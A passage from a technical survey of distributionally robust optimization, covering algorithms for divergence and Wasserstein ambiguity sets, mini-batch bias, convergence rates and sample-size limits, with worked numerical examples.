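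### Replacing N weights by one threshold

For the chi-squared ball, the worst weights are always proportional to max(ℓᵢ − b, 0) for some threshold b. Solving the dual for λ leaves a problem with one unknown:

$$\min_b\;\; b+\sqrt{(1+\tau)\,\frac1N\sum_i\max(\ell_i-b,\,0)^2}.$$

With τ = 1, the best b for the five losses is about 2.17. Losses 1 and 2 are below it and get no weight, while 3, 4 and 5 get 15%, 33% and 52%. Raising b concentrates the weights and increases the divergence, so bisection can find the b at which the divergence equals τ. Alternatively, sorting the losses leaves at most N candidates for the group with positive weight, and running sums give the answer for each.

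For the Kullback–Leibler ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), and finding λ requires a search. At λ = 1, the five losses get weights of about 1%, 3%, 9%, 23% and 64%.

The worst-case weights q₁, …, q_N also give the gradient for the outer problem, which is the weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses. Each step of gradient descent on the robust objective therefore requires computing N losses, sorting them, and computing up to N gradients. With a million training images, each step means a full pass through the data.

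### Why a mini-batch gives too low a value

Ordinary training avoids a full pass over the data by using a mini-batch, a small random subset whose average gradient equals the full gradient in expectation. But the worst case over a mini-batch is, on average, lower than the worst case over all the data. For CVaR at 40% and the five losses, a batch of one has only one possible weight, so its worst case is the loss itself, and the average over all batches is 3. Training on batches of one is therefore the same as SAA. With two losses in the batch, the cap on each weight, 1/(0.4 × 2), exceeds 1, so all the weight goes to the larger loss.

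| Batch size | Average CVaR over all batches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 4.35 |
| 5 (all data) | 4.50 |

For the chi-squared ball with τ = 0.25, batches of two average 3.50 instead of 3.71.

The bias has the same cause as the optimism of SAA. By duality, the robust value is an average over the data, minimized over one or two multipliers. Minimizing separately on each batch fits the multipliers to that batch, so Kleywegt and Shapiro's inequality applies with the multipliers in place of the decision.

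The bias is worse when α is small. With α = 1% and a batch of 10, all the weight goes to the largest of the ten losses, so the estimate is much closer to the average of the worst 10% of losses than to the average of the worst 1%. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true CVaR is 0.995, but the batch estimate averages 0.909 with batches of 10 and 0.990 with batches of 100.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds this bias for losses between 0 and B. With a batch of n samples, the bias is at most on the order of B/√(αn) for CVaR and B√((1+τ)/n) for a chi-squared ball. The bound is smaller, on the order of B²/(λn), for the penalized problem, which penalizes divergence with a fixed weight λ instead of limiting it.

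With a fixed batch size, the method converges to the solution of a less robust problem. Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024), in *DRAGO*, give this bias as a reason for designing algorithms specifically for DRO. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead increase the batch size during training, so the bias shrinks.

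### Unstable gradients in the dual

The dual is an average over the data of a function of θ, λ and μ, so a single random data point gives an unbiased gradient in all three. This suggests an easier way to train, but the function contains (ℓᵢ − μ)/λ, and its gradients grow without bound as λ approaches zero.

For the five losses with τ = 0.25, the best multipliers are μ = 3 and λ = 1.41. At these values, the λ-gradient from a single loss lies between −0.25 and 0.25. If noise pushes λ down to 0.1, the loss 5 gives a λ-gradient of about −100, while the loss 3 gives 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, drawing the 5 then raises λ to about 10. The λ-gradient cannot exceed τ, so each later step lowers λ by at most 0.025, and returning to 1.41 takes at least about 350 steps.

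In *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, Namkoong and Duchi (2016) report that stochastic gradient descent on the dual failed in extensive simulations, even when they imposed a lower limit on the dual variable λ that shrank over time. Ghosh and colleagues found that λ was likely to approach zero in their experiments. The usual convergence theory also does not apply because, as Li notes, the dual's domain is unbounded and its objective is typically not globally Lipschitz.

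CVaR is better behaved because its dual has no λ. The function to average is μ + max(ℓᵢ − μ, 0)/α, and its gradient in θ has norm at most G/α, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in θ. In the standard analysis, the number of steps grows with the square of this bound, and so with 1/α², which is a factor of 10,000 for the worst 1% of cases (α = 0.01).

### Sampling from the worst-case weights

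Namkoong and Duchi treat the weights as variables in their own right and look for a saddle point, a pair (θ, q) where θ is best against the weights q and q is worst for θ. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw one observation i with probability qᵢ and take an ordinary gradient step on its loss. Drawing from q makes this gradient unbiased for the weighted average.
2. Estimate the vector of all N losses by putting ℓᵢ/qᵢ in position i and zero everywhere else. If the weights are equal and the draw is the loss 5, the estimate is (0, 0, 0, 0, 25), which is right on average.
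3. Move the weights in the direction of this estimate and project them back onto the ball.

Step 3 changes every weight, but a balanced search tree that stores sums of the weights reduces the work to O(log N) operations. For the chi-squared ball, the method also keeps each weight above a small fraction of 1/N so that ℓᵢ/qᵢ cannot become too large.

For convex losses between 0 and 1, with decisions in a set of radius R, the number of steps to reach accuracy ε is on the order of

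$$\frac{R^2G^2+N\tau/2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Namkoong and Duchi set the radius τ proportional to 1/N, so Nτ is constant and the count is comparable to that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A radius this small suits a confidence bound on the loss. For a fixed τ, the count grows with N. With a million observations and τ = 0.25, Nτ/2 is 125,000.

The largest experiment involved classifying 723,969 news documents with 47,236 features. Its setting corresponds to a τ of about 0.00014, which adds roughly 1% of the loss's standard deviation to the mean loss. The method quickly came within about 2% of the optimal value, and full gradient descent eventually got closer. On a synthetic problem with 2,000 examples, an interior-point solver gave accurate solutions but scaled poorly.

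### Large batches and multilevel estimates

Levy and colleagues optimize over θ alone and make the bias small. The direct way is to use a batch large enough to bring the bias below ε, which for CVaR takes on the order of B²/(αε²) observations per step. With B = 1, α = 10% and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,000 observations, and halving ε quadruples that number.

Multilevel Monte Carlo, in a form due to Blanchet and Glynn, obtains the small bias of a large batch while drawing far fewer losses on average. Suppose the goal is to estimate 4.35, the average that batches of four give in the five-loss example. The method draws one loss with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/2, and four with probability 1/4. If it draws one loss, it uses that loss as the estimate. Otherwise, it takes the first loss drawn and adds a correction, which is the CVaR of the whole batch minus the average CVaR of its two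 halves, divided by the probability of drawing that batch size. Before the division, this difference averages 1 for pairs and 0.35 for fours. Dividing by the probability offsets how often each batch size is drawn, so the estimate averages 3 + 1 + 0.35 = 4.35. The method uses 2.25 losses on average.

With this scheme, each step uses about ten observations on average and has the bias of a batch of 1,024. The estimate is noisier, however, because the method multiplies a rare correction by a large factor. If the four losses drawn are 1, 2, 4 and 5 in that order, the estimate is 5.5, more than any of the losses. Levy and colleagues proved that this noise stays manageable for gradients. For CVaR, the mean squared length of the estimated gradient is on the order of G²/α, up to logarithmic factors, which replaces the 1/α² in the count above with 1/α.

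| Method | CVaR of worst α | Chi-squared ball, radius τ | Chi-squared penalty, price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All N gradients at each step | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| Large mini-batches | 1/(αε⁴) | (1 + τ)/ε⁴ | 1/(λε³) |
| Multilevel estimates | 1/(αε²) | τ/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower bound | 1/(αε²) | τ/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

These are orders of magnitude for the number of gradient evaluations, assuming convex losses, small ε, α and λ, and τ ≥ 1. They omit G, R, B and logarithmic factors. A mini-batch never needs more than N observations, so N/ε² is also an upper bound on the second row.

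With a million observations, α = 10% and ε = 0.01, the gradient evaluation counts for CVaR are 10¹⁰ for full passes, 10⁹ for large mini-batches and 10⁵ for multilevel estimates, which matches the lower bound. The factor 1/α is unavoidable because only a fraction α of random draws come from the tail.

The extra factor of 1/ε for the ball comes from the multiplier. Requiring λ ≥ λ₀ raises the dual value by at most λ₀τ, because G(λ), the worst case after subtracting λ per unit of divergence, does not increase with λ. Choosing λ₀ = ε/τ keeps this error to at most ε, and the count for the penalty problem, 1/(λ₀ε²), becomes τ/ε³. The lower bound for the ball is τ/ε², so the multilevel method may not be optimal for it.

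In 2020, Levy and colleagues tested their algorithms on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The algorithms were 9 to 36 times as efficient as full-batch methods. This gain is much smaller than the worst-case counts suggest, but such counts are a poor guide to constants or to how hard a particular data set is.

### Faster methods under extra conditions

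A dependence on N can be worth accepting when the target accuracy is high. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) gives a method that repeatedly minimizes the robust objective within a small ball around the current decision. No loss can change much inside this ball, so the weights computed at its center remain nearly correct and give gradients with little noise. For a φ-divergence ball of radius 1, the method needs on the order of N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² loss and gradient evaluations. With a million observations and ε = 0.01, that is about 2 × 10⁷, compared with 10⁶ for multilevel estimates on a chi-squared ball. At ε = 0.001, this method needs about 10⁸ and multilevel estimates need about 10⁹.

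All these counts rise quickly with accuracy. Under a 1/ε² rate, going from ε = 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the work by 10,000. Mehta and colleagues obtained a rate proportional to log(1/ε), under which the same change only doubles the number of steps. Their method, DRAGO, solves a problem with a penalty λ on divergence and a penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² on the decision, and with batches of size b it takes on the order of

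$$\Big(\frac Nb+\frac{\kappa L}{\gamma}+\frac Nb\sqrt{\frac{NG^2}{\gamma\lambda}}\Big)\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

steps. Here L limits how fast the gradient of each loss changes with θ, and κ is N times the largest weight that any observation can receive, which is 1/α for CVaR.

DRAGO stores the most recent loss, weight and gradient of every observation and refreshes one block of them at each step. It estimates the full weighted gradient from the stored values plus a correction from a random block. As θ and q converge, the stored values become accurate and the noise in the estimate disappears. The analysis requires the losses to be convex with Lipschitz gradients and both penalties to be positive. Storing the gradients requires memory for N × d numbers for a model with d parameters, which is impractical for a large neural network.

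For the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the robust objective is λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], and averaging over a mini-batch inside the logarithm gives a biased estimate. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2025) changes the divergence slightly so that no ratio tᵢ can exceed 1/β, for a chosen β between 0 and 1. The dual exponential then becomes a softplus function, log(1 + βe^s)/β − 1, which grows only linearly for large s. Stochastic gradients of the new objective are unbiased, and each is at most 1/β times the gradient of the loss plus a constant. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the weight on the largest of the five losses falls from 64% to 35%.

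Their guarantee for λ = 1 requires losses that are convex in θ and gradients with a root-mean-square length of at most M. It also uses K, the highest value over all decisions of the average of tᵢ² under the unmodified weights. This average is 1 for equal weights, 2.34 for the five losses and N if one observation takes all the weight. After T steps, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{R\sqrt{M^2+1}}{\beta\sqrt T}+2\beta K,$$

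where R measures the initial distance from the solution, including the range allowed for μ. Setting β = ε/(4K) gives accuracy ε after about 64K²R²(M² + 1)/ε⁴ steps. This has no explicit dependence on N, but it is a slower rate in ε than multilevel estimates have for the chi-squared penalty, and K can be large when λ is small relative to the spread of the losses.

*Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) combines a smoothed CVaR with mini-batches drawn from a changing distribution that favors the tail. With α = 1%, a uniform batch of 100 contains one tail observation on average, so most of its samples contribute nothing to the CVaR gradient. The method also uses the importance weights to estimate whether it is close enough to a solution to stop.

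### Models with nonconvex losses

When the loss is not convex in θ, as in neural networks, the usual target is a point where the gradient of the robust objective has length at most ε. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin and colleagues, 2021) studies the penalized problem with smooth losses. The gradient g of the dual objective can change faster where it is already large, so its rate of change has no fixed limit. Jin and colleagues showed that the rate is at most K₀ + K₁‖g‖, for constants K₀ and K₁. The constant K₀ contains a term proportional to 1/λ, so a weak penalty makes the problem harder.

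A step proportional to such a gradient can overshoot badly. Their algorithm therefore divides the mini-batch gradient by its length, which fixes the length of every step, and uses momentum, an average of recent gradients. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Revisiting Large-Scale Non-Convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2025) showed that momentum is unnecessary. They also gave a variance-reduced method that needs on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations. Ignoring constants, that is 10⁶ instead of 10⁸ at ε = 0.01. Both rates match those of standard methods for smooth nonconvex losses without robustness.

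A limit on divergence, as opposed to a penalty, brings back the problem of small λ. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) keeps λ above a floor λ₀ and alternates mini-batch steps in θ and in the multipliers. The approximate objective is convex in the multipliers even though it is not convex in θ. For divergences of chi-squared type, the gradient in the multipliers can change at a rate of up to

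$$\frac1{\lambda_0}+\frac{2C}{\lambda_0^2}+\frac{C^2}{\lambda_0^3},$$

where C is the width of the range allowed for μ. With C = 1, this limit is 1,210 at λ₀ = 0.1 and about a million at λ₀ = 0.01, and a safe step size shrinks in proportion.

The proofs above do not cover Adam, the optimizer used to train most neural networks, which combines momentum with step sizes adapted to past gradients. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) proves convergence to an ε-stationary point for a method that uses momentum and adaptive step sizes and updates the data weights alongside the model. The proof assumes bounded gradients and bounded noise.

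A stationary point of a nonconvex objective can be far from the best decision, so these results don't bound how far the final model is from the most robust one. But one pass through the training data is enough to compute the final model's exact worst-case loss over the ball.

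## Approximate methods for Wasserstein balls

Wasserstein balls are harder to train against than divergence balls, because every data point requires a search over z that is NP-hard in general. Approximate methods fix λ in advance, smooth the supremum, bound it from above, or search a smaller set of decisions. Two methods from 2026 keep the problem exact but avoid large convex reformulations.

### Fixing the penalty

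Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, choose the multiplier λ and let the radius follow from it. They minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^2\big],$$

which is the type-2 dual without the search over λ. Each training step draws a data point, moves it uphill on the penalized loss for a few gradient steps, and then takes an ordinary gradient step in θ at the moved point. If the uphill search finds the maximum, this gives an unbiased gradient of the objective. The best z also shifts as θ changes, but at a maximum that shift has no first-order effect on the value.

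The size of λ determines whether the uphill search can get stuck. For the loss zᵀAz with a symmetric matrix A, the matrix of second derivatives of zᵀAz − λ‖z − z₀‖² is 2(A − λI). All its eigenvalues are negative exactly when λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of A. The penalized loss is then strictly concave, and its only peak is at

$$z^\star=\lambda(\lambda I-A)^{-1}z_0.$$

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the data point is (1, 0). With λ = 4, the penalized loss peaks at (2.4, 1.6). Gradient ascent with a step size of 1/6 reduces the distance to the peak by a third at every step, so about 0.2% of the initial distance remains after 15 steps. With λ = 2, the supremum is infinite because the penalized loss grows without limit along the direction (1, 1).

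For any loss whose gradient in z is L-Lipschitz, the penalized loss is concave in z once λ exceeds L/2. Sinha and colleagues give the threshold as L because they scale the transport cost to have half the curvature of ‖z − zᵢ‖².

A large λ means a small radius, so the concavity guarantee may not cover the amount of robustness a modeler wants. For the loss sin z with one data point at 0, L = 1 and the smallest λ with a guarantee is 1/2. At that value the point moves to 0.74, where the loss is 0.67. For larger radii the worst-case loss rises to 1, but the penalized loss is no longer concave everywhere, so the guarantee does not apply.

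The user learns the radius only after solving the penalized problem, by measuring how far the points moved. In the earlier example with loss z² and data 0 and 2, setting λ = 3 leaves the point 0 in place and moves the point 2 to 3. The average squared distance is 0.5, so the radius is about 0.71, and the average loss at the moved points is 4.5. This is the exact worst case for that radius. For any other radius r, λr² plus the penalized average gives only an upper bound, such as the 6 found earlier for r = 1. That bound is valid only if the uphill searches found the true maxima.

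When the loss is smooth in both θ and z but not convex in θ, the average squared length of the gradient after T steps of outer training is on the order of the usual 1/√T, plus an error proportional to the inaccuracy of the uphill search. The constant grows without limit as λ approaches the threshold, because the best z becomes increasingly sensitive to small changes in θ.

The method resembles adversarial training, which protects a classifier against small changes to its inputs. Adversarial training maximizes the loss at each data point over perturbations of length at most r, which corresponds to a type-∞ ball. The penalized version sets no common limit on perturbation length, and points where the loss rises steeply move farther. Popular versions of adversarial training search with one or several gradient steps, without a guarantee of finding the worst perturbation. The penalized version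 also lacks this guarantee when λ is below the threshold, or when the network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose kinks make the gradient jump. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner search is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and recommend smooth activation functions such as exponential linear units.

Their main experiment trained a small convolutional network with such units on the MNIST digits, with λ set to about 0.37 and 15 uphill steps per image. The penalized loss was concave at 98% of the training images, so even here the guarantee was incomplete. All the methods reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under small attacks, the penalized method made fewer errors than SAA and three kinds of adversarial training. Under large attacks, it did worse than the other adversarial methods. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as with SAA, which is typical of adversarial training.

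### Replacing the supremum by a log-average

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, change the distance so that no search for a maximum remains. The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the transport cost, with a weight η > 0, which makes it cheaper to spread mass out than to concentrate it on a few points. The dual of the inner problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\;\lambda\bar r+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda\eta\,\log\mathbb E_{z\sim K_i}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta,z)/(\lambda\eta)}\Big],$$

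where r̄ is the transport budget adjusted by a constant. If the cost is the squared Euclidean distance and outcomes can be any vector, Kᵢ is a normal distribution centered at zᵢ with variance η/2 in each coordinate. The logarithm is the one from the Kullback–Leibler penalty in the previous section, now applied to a cloud of points around each observation. High losses dominate the exponential average, so the log-average approaches the supremum of the Wasserstein dual as η goes to zero.

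For the loss z², the log-average at a data point zᵢ has a closed form:

$$\frac{\lambda z_i^2}{\lambda-1}+\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}.$$

The first term is the exact supremum and the second is the effect of smoothing. For data points 0 and 2 with r̄ = 1, the optimal dual value is 6.47 at η = 1 and 5.89 at η = 0.1, compared with 5.83 for the Wasserstein ball. When r̄ = 0, the set contains only the distribution of the sample with normal noise added, so the problem is SAA on noisy copies of the data.

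The worst-case distribution is also different. It has a density over the whole space, with bumps near the points (at most N + 1) where the Wasserstein worst case would put its mass. Wang and colleagues consider this more realistic when the true distribution is continuous.

Their algorithm draws a data point, draws a batch of samples from Kᵢ, and takes a gradient step on the log of the batch average. This log has the same downward bias as mini-batches in divergence balls, and the multilevel estimates described there reduce it. The steps use mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that can measure distance in a way suited to the decision set. A separate one-dimensional search over λ avoids the unstable gradients described earlier.

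For losses that are convex and Lipschitz in θ and lie between 0 and a constant, Wang and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of 1/ε² samples for accuracy ε, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ for ordinary batches. The 1/ε² rate does not depend on N and is the best possible even for SAA. However, ε measures accuracy on the Sinkhorn problem, and the rate is for fixed λ and η.

Small values of η approximate the Wasserstein problem well but make sampling hard. In the example, the worst case moves the point 2 to about 3.41. With η = 0.1, the samples around 2 have a standard deviation of 0.22, and fewer than one in a billion reach 3.41, so any realistic batch would give a value much too low. With η = 1, about 2% reach it. In high dimensions, samples can just as easily miss a narrow peak in the loss, so smoothing does not contradict the NP-hardness of the original problem.

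Wang and colleagues compared running times with SAA and with type-2 Wasserstein DRO, using the best available method for the latter in each case.

| Problem | SAA | Wasserstein | Sinkhorn | How they solved the Wasserstein problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor, N = 100 | 0.018 s | 1.31 s | 0.11 s | Linear program on 200 candidate demands |
| Portfolio, 100 assets, N = 100 | 0.023 s | 0.059 s | 0.48 s | Exact convex program |
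| CIFAR10, 10 classes, N = 50,000 | 10.6 s | 53 s | 47 s | Uphill search, no guarantee |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes, N = 90,000 | 45.5 s | 347 s | 198 s | Uphill search, no guarantee |

The last two rows use a linear classifier on 512 features from a pretrained network. Sinkhorn DRO was about eight times slower on the portfolio problem, which has an exact program, so there is little computational reason to use it for such problems. It was faster where the alternative was a grid or a heuristic. The image problems have no known exact Wasserstein solution, so the comparison there is between two approximations of different objectives, neither with a bound on its optimality gap.

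### Upper bounds from moments

Zhang and Zhong keep the Wasserstein ball and replace each supremum by an upper bound from semidefinite programming. Their method applies when the loss is a maximum of polynomials in z, polynomial inequalities describe the support, and the order p of the ball is even. The penalized loss is then also a polynomial in z.

Maximizing a polynomial over points is the same as maximizing its average over distributions, and that average depends only on the distribution's moments. For instance, the average of 3z² − z is 3m₂ − m₁, where m₁ is the mean of z and m₂ is the mean of z². The objective is therefore linear in the moments, and the hard part is describing which lists of numbers are the moments of some distribution on the support. A relaxation imposes only some of the necessary conditions. For m₁ and m₂ alone, the condition is that the variance m₂ − m₁² is not negative,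 or equivalently that the matrix with rows (1, m₁) and (m₁, m₂) is positive semidefinite. Level k of the relaxation uses all moments up to degree 2k and the matching matrix conditions, including some for the support. The relaxation allows every true list of moments and possibly others, so its value is at least the true supremum. Higher levels add conditions, so the bound never gets worse.

An example from the paper shows how a false list can pass. The outcome has three coordinates, with z₃ at least as large as the length of (z₁, z₂), and the only data point is the origin. The loss z₁ − z₃ can never be positive, so the worst case is 0 at every radius. At level 1, the program accepts a mean of r/√2 for z₁, a mean of 0 for z₃ and a mean square of r²/2 for both, so its bound is at least r/√2. No distribution has these moments, because a coordinate that is never negative and has mean 0 must always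 be 0. Level 2 rules out this list by requiring the mean of z₃ times the mean of z₃³ to be at least the square of the mean of z₃².

The amount of computation rises quickly with the level. With 11 uncertain quantities, level 1 has 78 moments (counting the total probability of one), level 2 has 1,365 and level 3 has 12,376. Each data point has its own semidefinite program, so separate computers can solve them. An outer method combines their solutions into a slope for θ and λ. Hanasusanto and Kuhn's semidefinite program instead couples all the data points in one problem.

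Zhang and Zhong prove that a low, fixed level is often sufficient. Their earlier bound on the gap, a constant times r, also holds for one-stage problems if the degree of the loss in z is at most p. If the loss is a single polynomial and the support constraints are of a suitable convex type, the gap shrinks like r². The loss can have a higher degree if the support is bounded and the level is high enough.

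The degree condition matters when the support is unbounded. Let z have three nonnegative coordinates, with one data point at (1, 1, 1), a type-2 ball and the loss

$$3z_1z_2z_3-z_1^2z_2-z_1z_2^2-z_3^3.$$

This loss is never positive, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and it is 0 at the data point, so the worst case is 0 for every radius. But the relaxation gives infinity at every level that can represent the loss, because no sum of squares can certify the inequality. The relaxation can also be nonconvex in θ even when the loss is convex. It remains convex for squared errors, absolute errors and similar losses that apply a convex function of one variable to an expression linear in θ.

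In the main experiment, Zhang and Zhong fitted the 66 coefficients of a quadratic function of ten nonnegative inputs to between 10 and 100 observations, using absolute error as the loss. They compared the relaxation with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can solve the exact nonconvex searches by branching, and limited Gurobi to 600 seconds per problem. Gurobi ran out of time on 25 of the 40 robust problems, including 21 of the 28 with 40 or more observations. The relaxation, with its subproblems spread over ten processors, solved every problem in under six minutes. On the 15 problems that both solved, the optimal values were between 0.01 and 0.09 and differed by at most 0.001. At the smallest radius, Gurobi was about as fast as the relaxation and sometimes faster, which suggests that the exact searches are easy when λ is large.

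### Working with worst-case distributions directly

The exact convex programs for losses with concave pieces become slow for large samples. Chen and colleagues solve the same problems without writing these programs down. Their method makes larger problems practical to solve, but it does not extend the class of losses that can be solved exactly.

One way to find the worst case is to divide the transport budget among the observations. This works because the highest loss each observation can reach is a concave function of its share. At the optimum, the last unit of budget raises the loss by the same amount, λ, for every observation that receives a share. The joint problem therefore reduces to a search over λ and a small separate problem for each observation.

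The newsvendor example with an order of 50 and a type-2 ball of radius 3 shows how the budget is divided. The average budget is 9 per day, or 45 over the five days. On a day with a demand of 50 or less, a budget of b can reduce demand by √b units, which lowers profit by 4√b. The worst case gives each of the four such days an equal share of 11.25, because the last unit of budget then lowers profit by the same amount, about 0.6, on each day. Each loses 3.35 units of demand, which gives the expected profit of 91.3 stated earlier. The day with demand 80 receives nothing, because its demand has to drop by 30 before any sale is lost, so budget used there lowers profit by at most 1/30 per unit.

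In each round, the outer method computes the worst distribution for the current decision and takes a gradient step in θ against it. After on the order of 1/ε² rounds, the averages of the decisions and distributions are within ε of a saddle point, where neither side can improve on its own. The number of simple operations needed to find an approximate worst distribution grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The averaged distribution gains points with each round, and a final step reduces it to at most N + n + 1 points, where n is the number of components in the decision. Chen and colleagues report that the method was significantly faster than leading solvers applied to the convex reformulation.

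Tian and Zeng (2026), in *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also look for worst-case distributions directly, but they keep every distribution they find. Their algorithm, BiCS, builds on the cutting-plane methods of robust optimization. Such a method chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the distributions stored so far, computes the worst distribution for that decision, and stores it too. That smallest loss is a lower bound on the optimum. The worst-case loss of any decision over all allowed distributions is an upper bound, and the method stops when the two bounds meet.

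Suppose the data are again 1, 2 and 6, the loss is |z − θ|, outcomes lie between 1 and 6, and the ball has radius 5, so it contains every distribution on that interval. If the sample is the only distribution stored at the start, three rounds are enough.

| Round | Decision θ | Lower bound | New worst distribution | Worst-case loss of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | All mass at 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.25 | All mass at 1 | 2.75 |
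| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | None needed | 2.5 |

Tian and Zeng apply their approach to moment sets, Wasserstein balls, and chance constraints, which limit the probability that a constraint fails. In their experiments, it outperformed the compact reformulations they tested and solved some cases where no such reformulation was available. It still has to find a worst-case distribution in every round, and if that search stops at a local peak, the method can end too early, as with the cuts described earlier.

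### Searching the line between two decisions

Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026), in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce the outer problem to one dimension. They compute the SAA decision θ₀, which is optimal at radius 0, and the fully robust decision θ∞, which minimizes the highest loss over the whole support and is optimal once the ball is large enough. They then consider only the decisions

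$$(1-s)\,\theta_0+s\,\theta_\infty,\qquad 0\le s\le1.$$

If the allowed decisions form a convex set, every point on this line is allowed.

For a given radius, the method computes the worst-case loss at a grid of values of s and keeps the best value. This still requires N global searches over z for each grid point, so the saving is modest. The method saves more when it replaces the usual way of choosing the radius, which is to compare several radii by cross-validation. Cross-validation repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, so comparing ten radii with five folds requires solving the DRO problem 50 times. The line does not depend on the radius, so the method can choose s instead, comparing values by their average loss on the held-out data. This requires solving one fully robust problem and six SAA problems (one per fold and one on all the data), without computing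 any worst cases over a ball.

If the grid includes both end points, the heuristic does at least as well on the robust objective as the better of the two. Meng and colleagues prove bounds on how far its objective value can be from optimal in special cases where the loss is a convex Lipschitz function of θᵀz. For general problems, they apply the same idea to a dual formulation, which gives a lower bound on the optimal value. The difference between the heuristic's value and this lower bound is the most the heuristic can be off by on that problem, and computing it doesn't require an exact solution.

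The approach has two weak points. First, the fully robust problem is itself NP-hard when the loss is convex in z, although solvers that add one bad scenario at a time often handle it in practice. It may also have no finite value if the support is unbounded. Second, the exact robust decisions trace a curve as the radius grows, and with several decision variables this curve can bend away from the line. With one variable, the line contains every decision between the two end points, which are 2 and 3.5 in the example with data 1, 2 and 6.

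Meng and colleagues tested the heuristic on a newsvendor with several products and on appointment scheduling, and compared it with SAA and Wasserstein DRO. Their computed bounds showed only a small gap on the robust objective. On new data, the heuristic achieved 85–110% of the median improvement of Wasserstein DRO over SAA for the newsvendor, and 45–70% for appointment scheduling. The heuristic can exceed 100% because the exact robust decision may not be the best one for the true distribution. They report that tuning s instead of the radius reduced computing time by several orders of magnitude.

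## How many samples a worst-case objective needs

The methods in the last two sections compute a worst case around the sample, which stands in for the unknown reference distribution P. The robust value is the worst-case expected loss over the ambiguity set around P. Its usual estimate is the SAA of the robust objective.

Estimating an ordinary mean to within ε takes on the order of B²/ε² samples whatever P is, because missing a rare outcome causes little error. If the outcome has probability p and loss B, the error is only pB. In a worst-case objective, the adversary can raise the probability of that outcome, and the number of samples needed depends on how much.

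### How far a ball can raise a rare probability

Suppose the loss is 1 at a bad outcome, which has probability p under P, and 0 otherwise. The robust value is then the highest probability q that any distribution in the ball gives to the bad outcome. Raising p to q multiplies the probability by t = q/p and uses pφ(t) = qφ(t)/t of the radius τ, plus a little more for lowering the probability of everything else. As p shrinks, t grows. If φ(t)/t levels off, a given radius allows roughly the same q however small p is, but if φ(t)/t grows without limit, q has to shrink to zero along with p.

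The table shows q for restricted balls of radius τ = 0.1, which only reweight outcomes that are possible under P.

| Probability p under P | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.01% | 10.01% | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 10.0001% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the total variation column, the value stays near 10% for every positive p and drops to 0 at p = 0. Reliably distinguishing a probability of one in a million from zero requires on the order of a million observations.

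### Divergences with no distribution-free bound

Li proves that if φ(t)/t has a finite limit as t → ∞, no estimator has a sample size that is enough for every reference distribution. The result covers total variation, the Hellinger distance with φ(t) = (√t − 1)², Burg entropy, and the Neyman chi-squared divergence with φ(t) = (t − 1)²/t. It also covers the essential supremum, the largest loss that can occur with positive probability, which corresponds to φ = 0.

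The proof compares two reference distributions. Under P₀ the bad outcome is impossible, so the robust value is 0. Under P₁ it has probability 1 in 10,000, so with total variation and τ = 0.1 the robust value is 0.1001. A sample of 5,000 observations from P₁ contains no bad outcome with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Such a sample looks exactly like one from P₀, so the SAA of the robust objective gives 0 instead of 0.1001.

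No estimator avoids this problem, because any estimate from a sample without bad outcomes is at least 0.05 away from one of the two robust values. In Li's general version, P₁ gives the bad outcome a small probability p. With at most 1/(2p) samples, every estimator has probability at least 1/4 of being off by at least a constant under at least one of P₀ and P₁. The constant depends only on φ and τ, while p can be arbitrarily small.

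Li also gives an upper bound for a fixed P that holds for every φ. It depends on how large the ratios t become in a nearly worst distribution. Under P₁ above, the ratio at the bad outcome is about 1,000. To use this bound, a modeler must know in advance how rare the outcomes that matter can be, and the sample may not show this.

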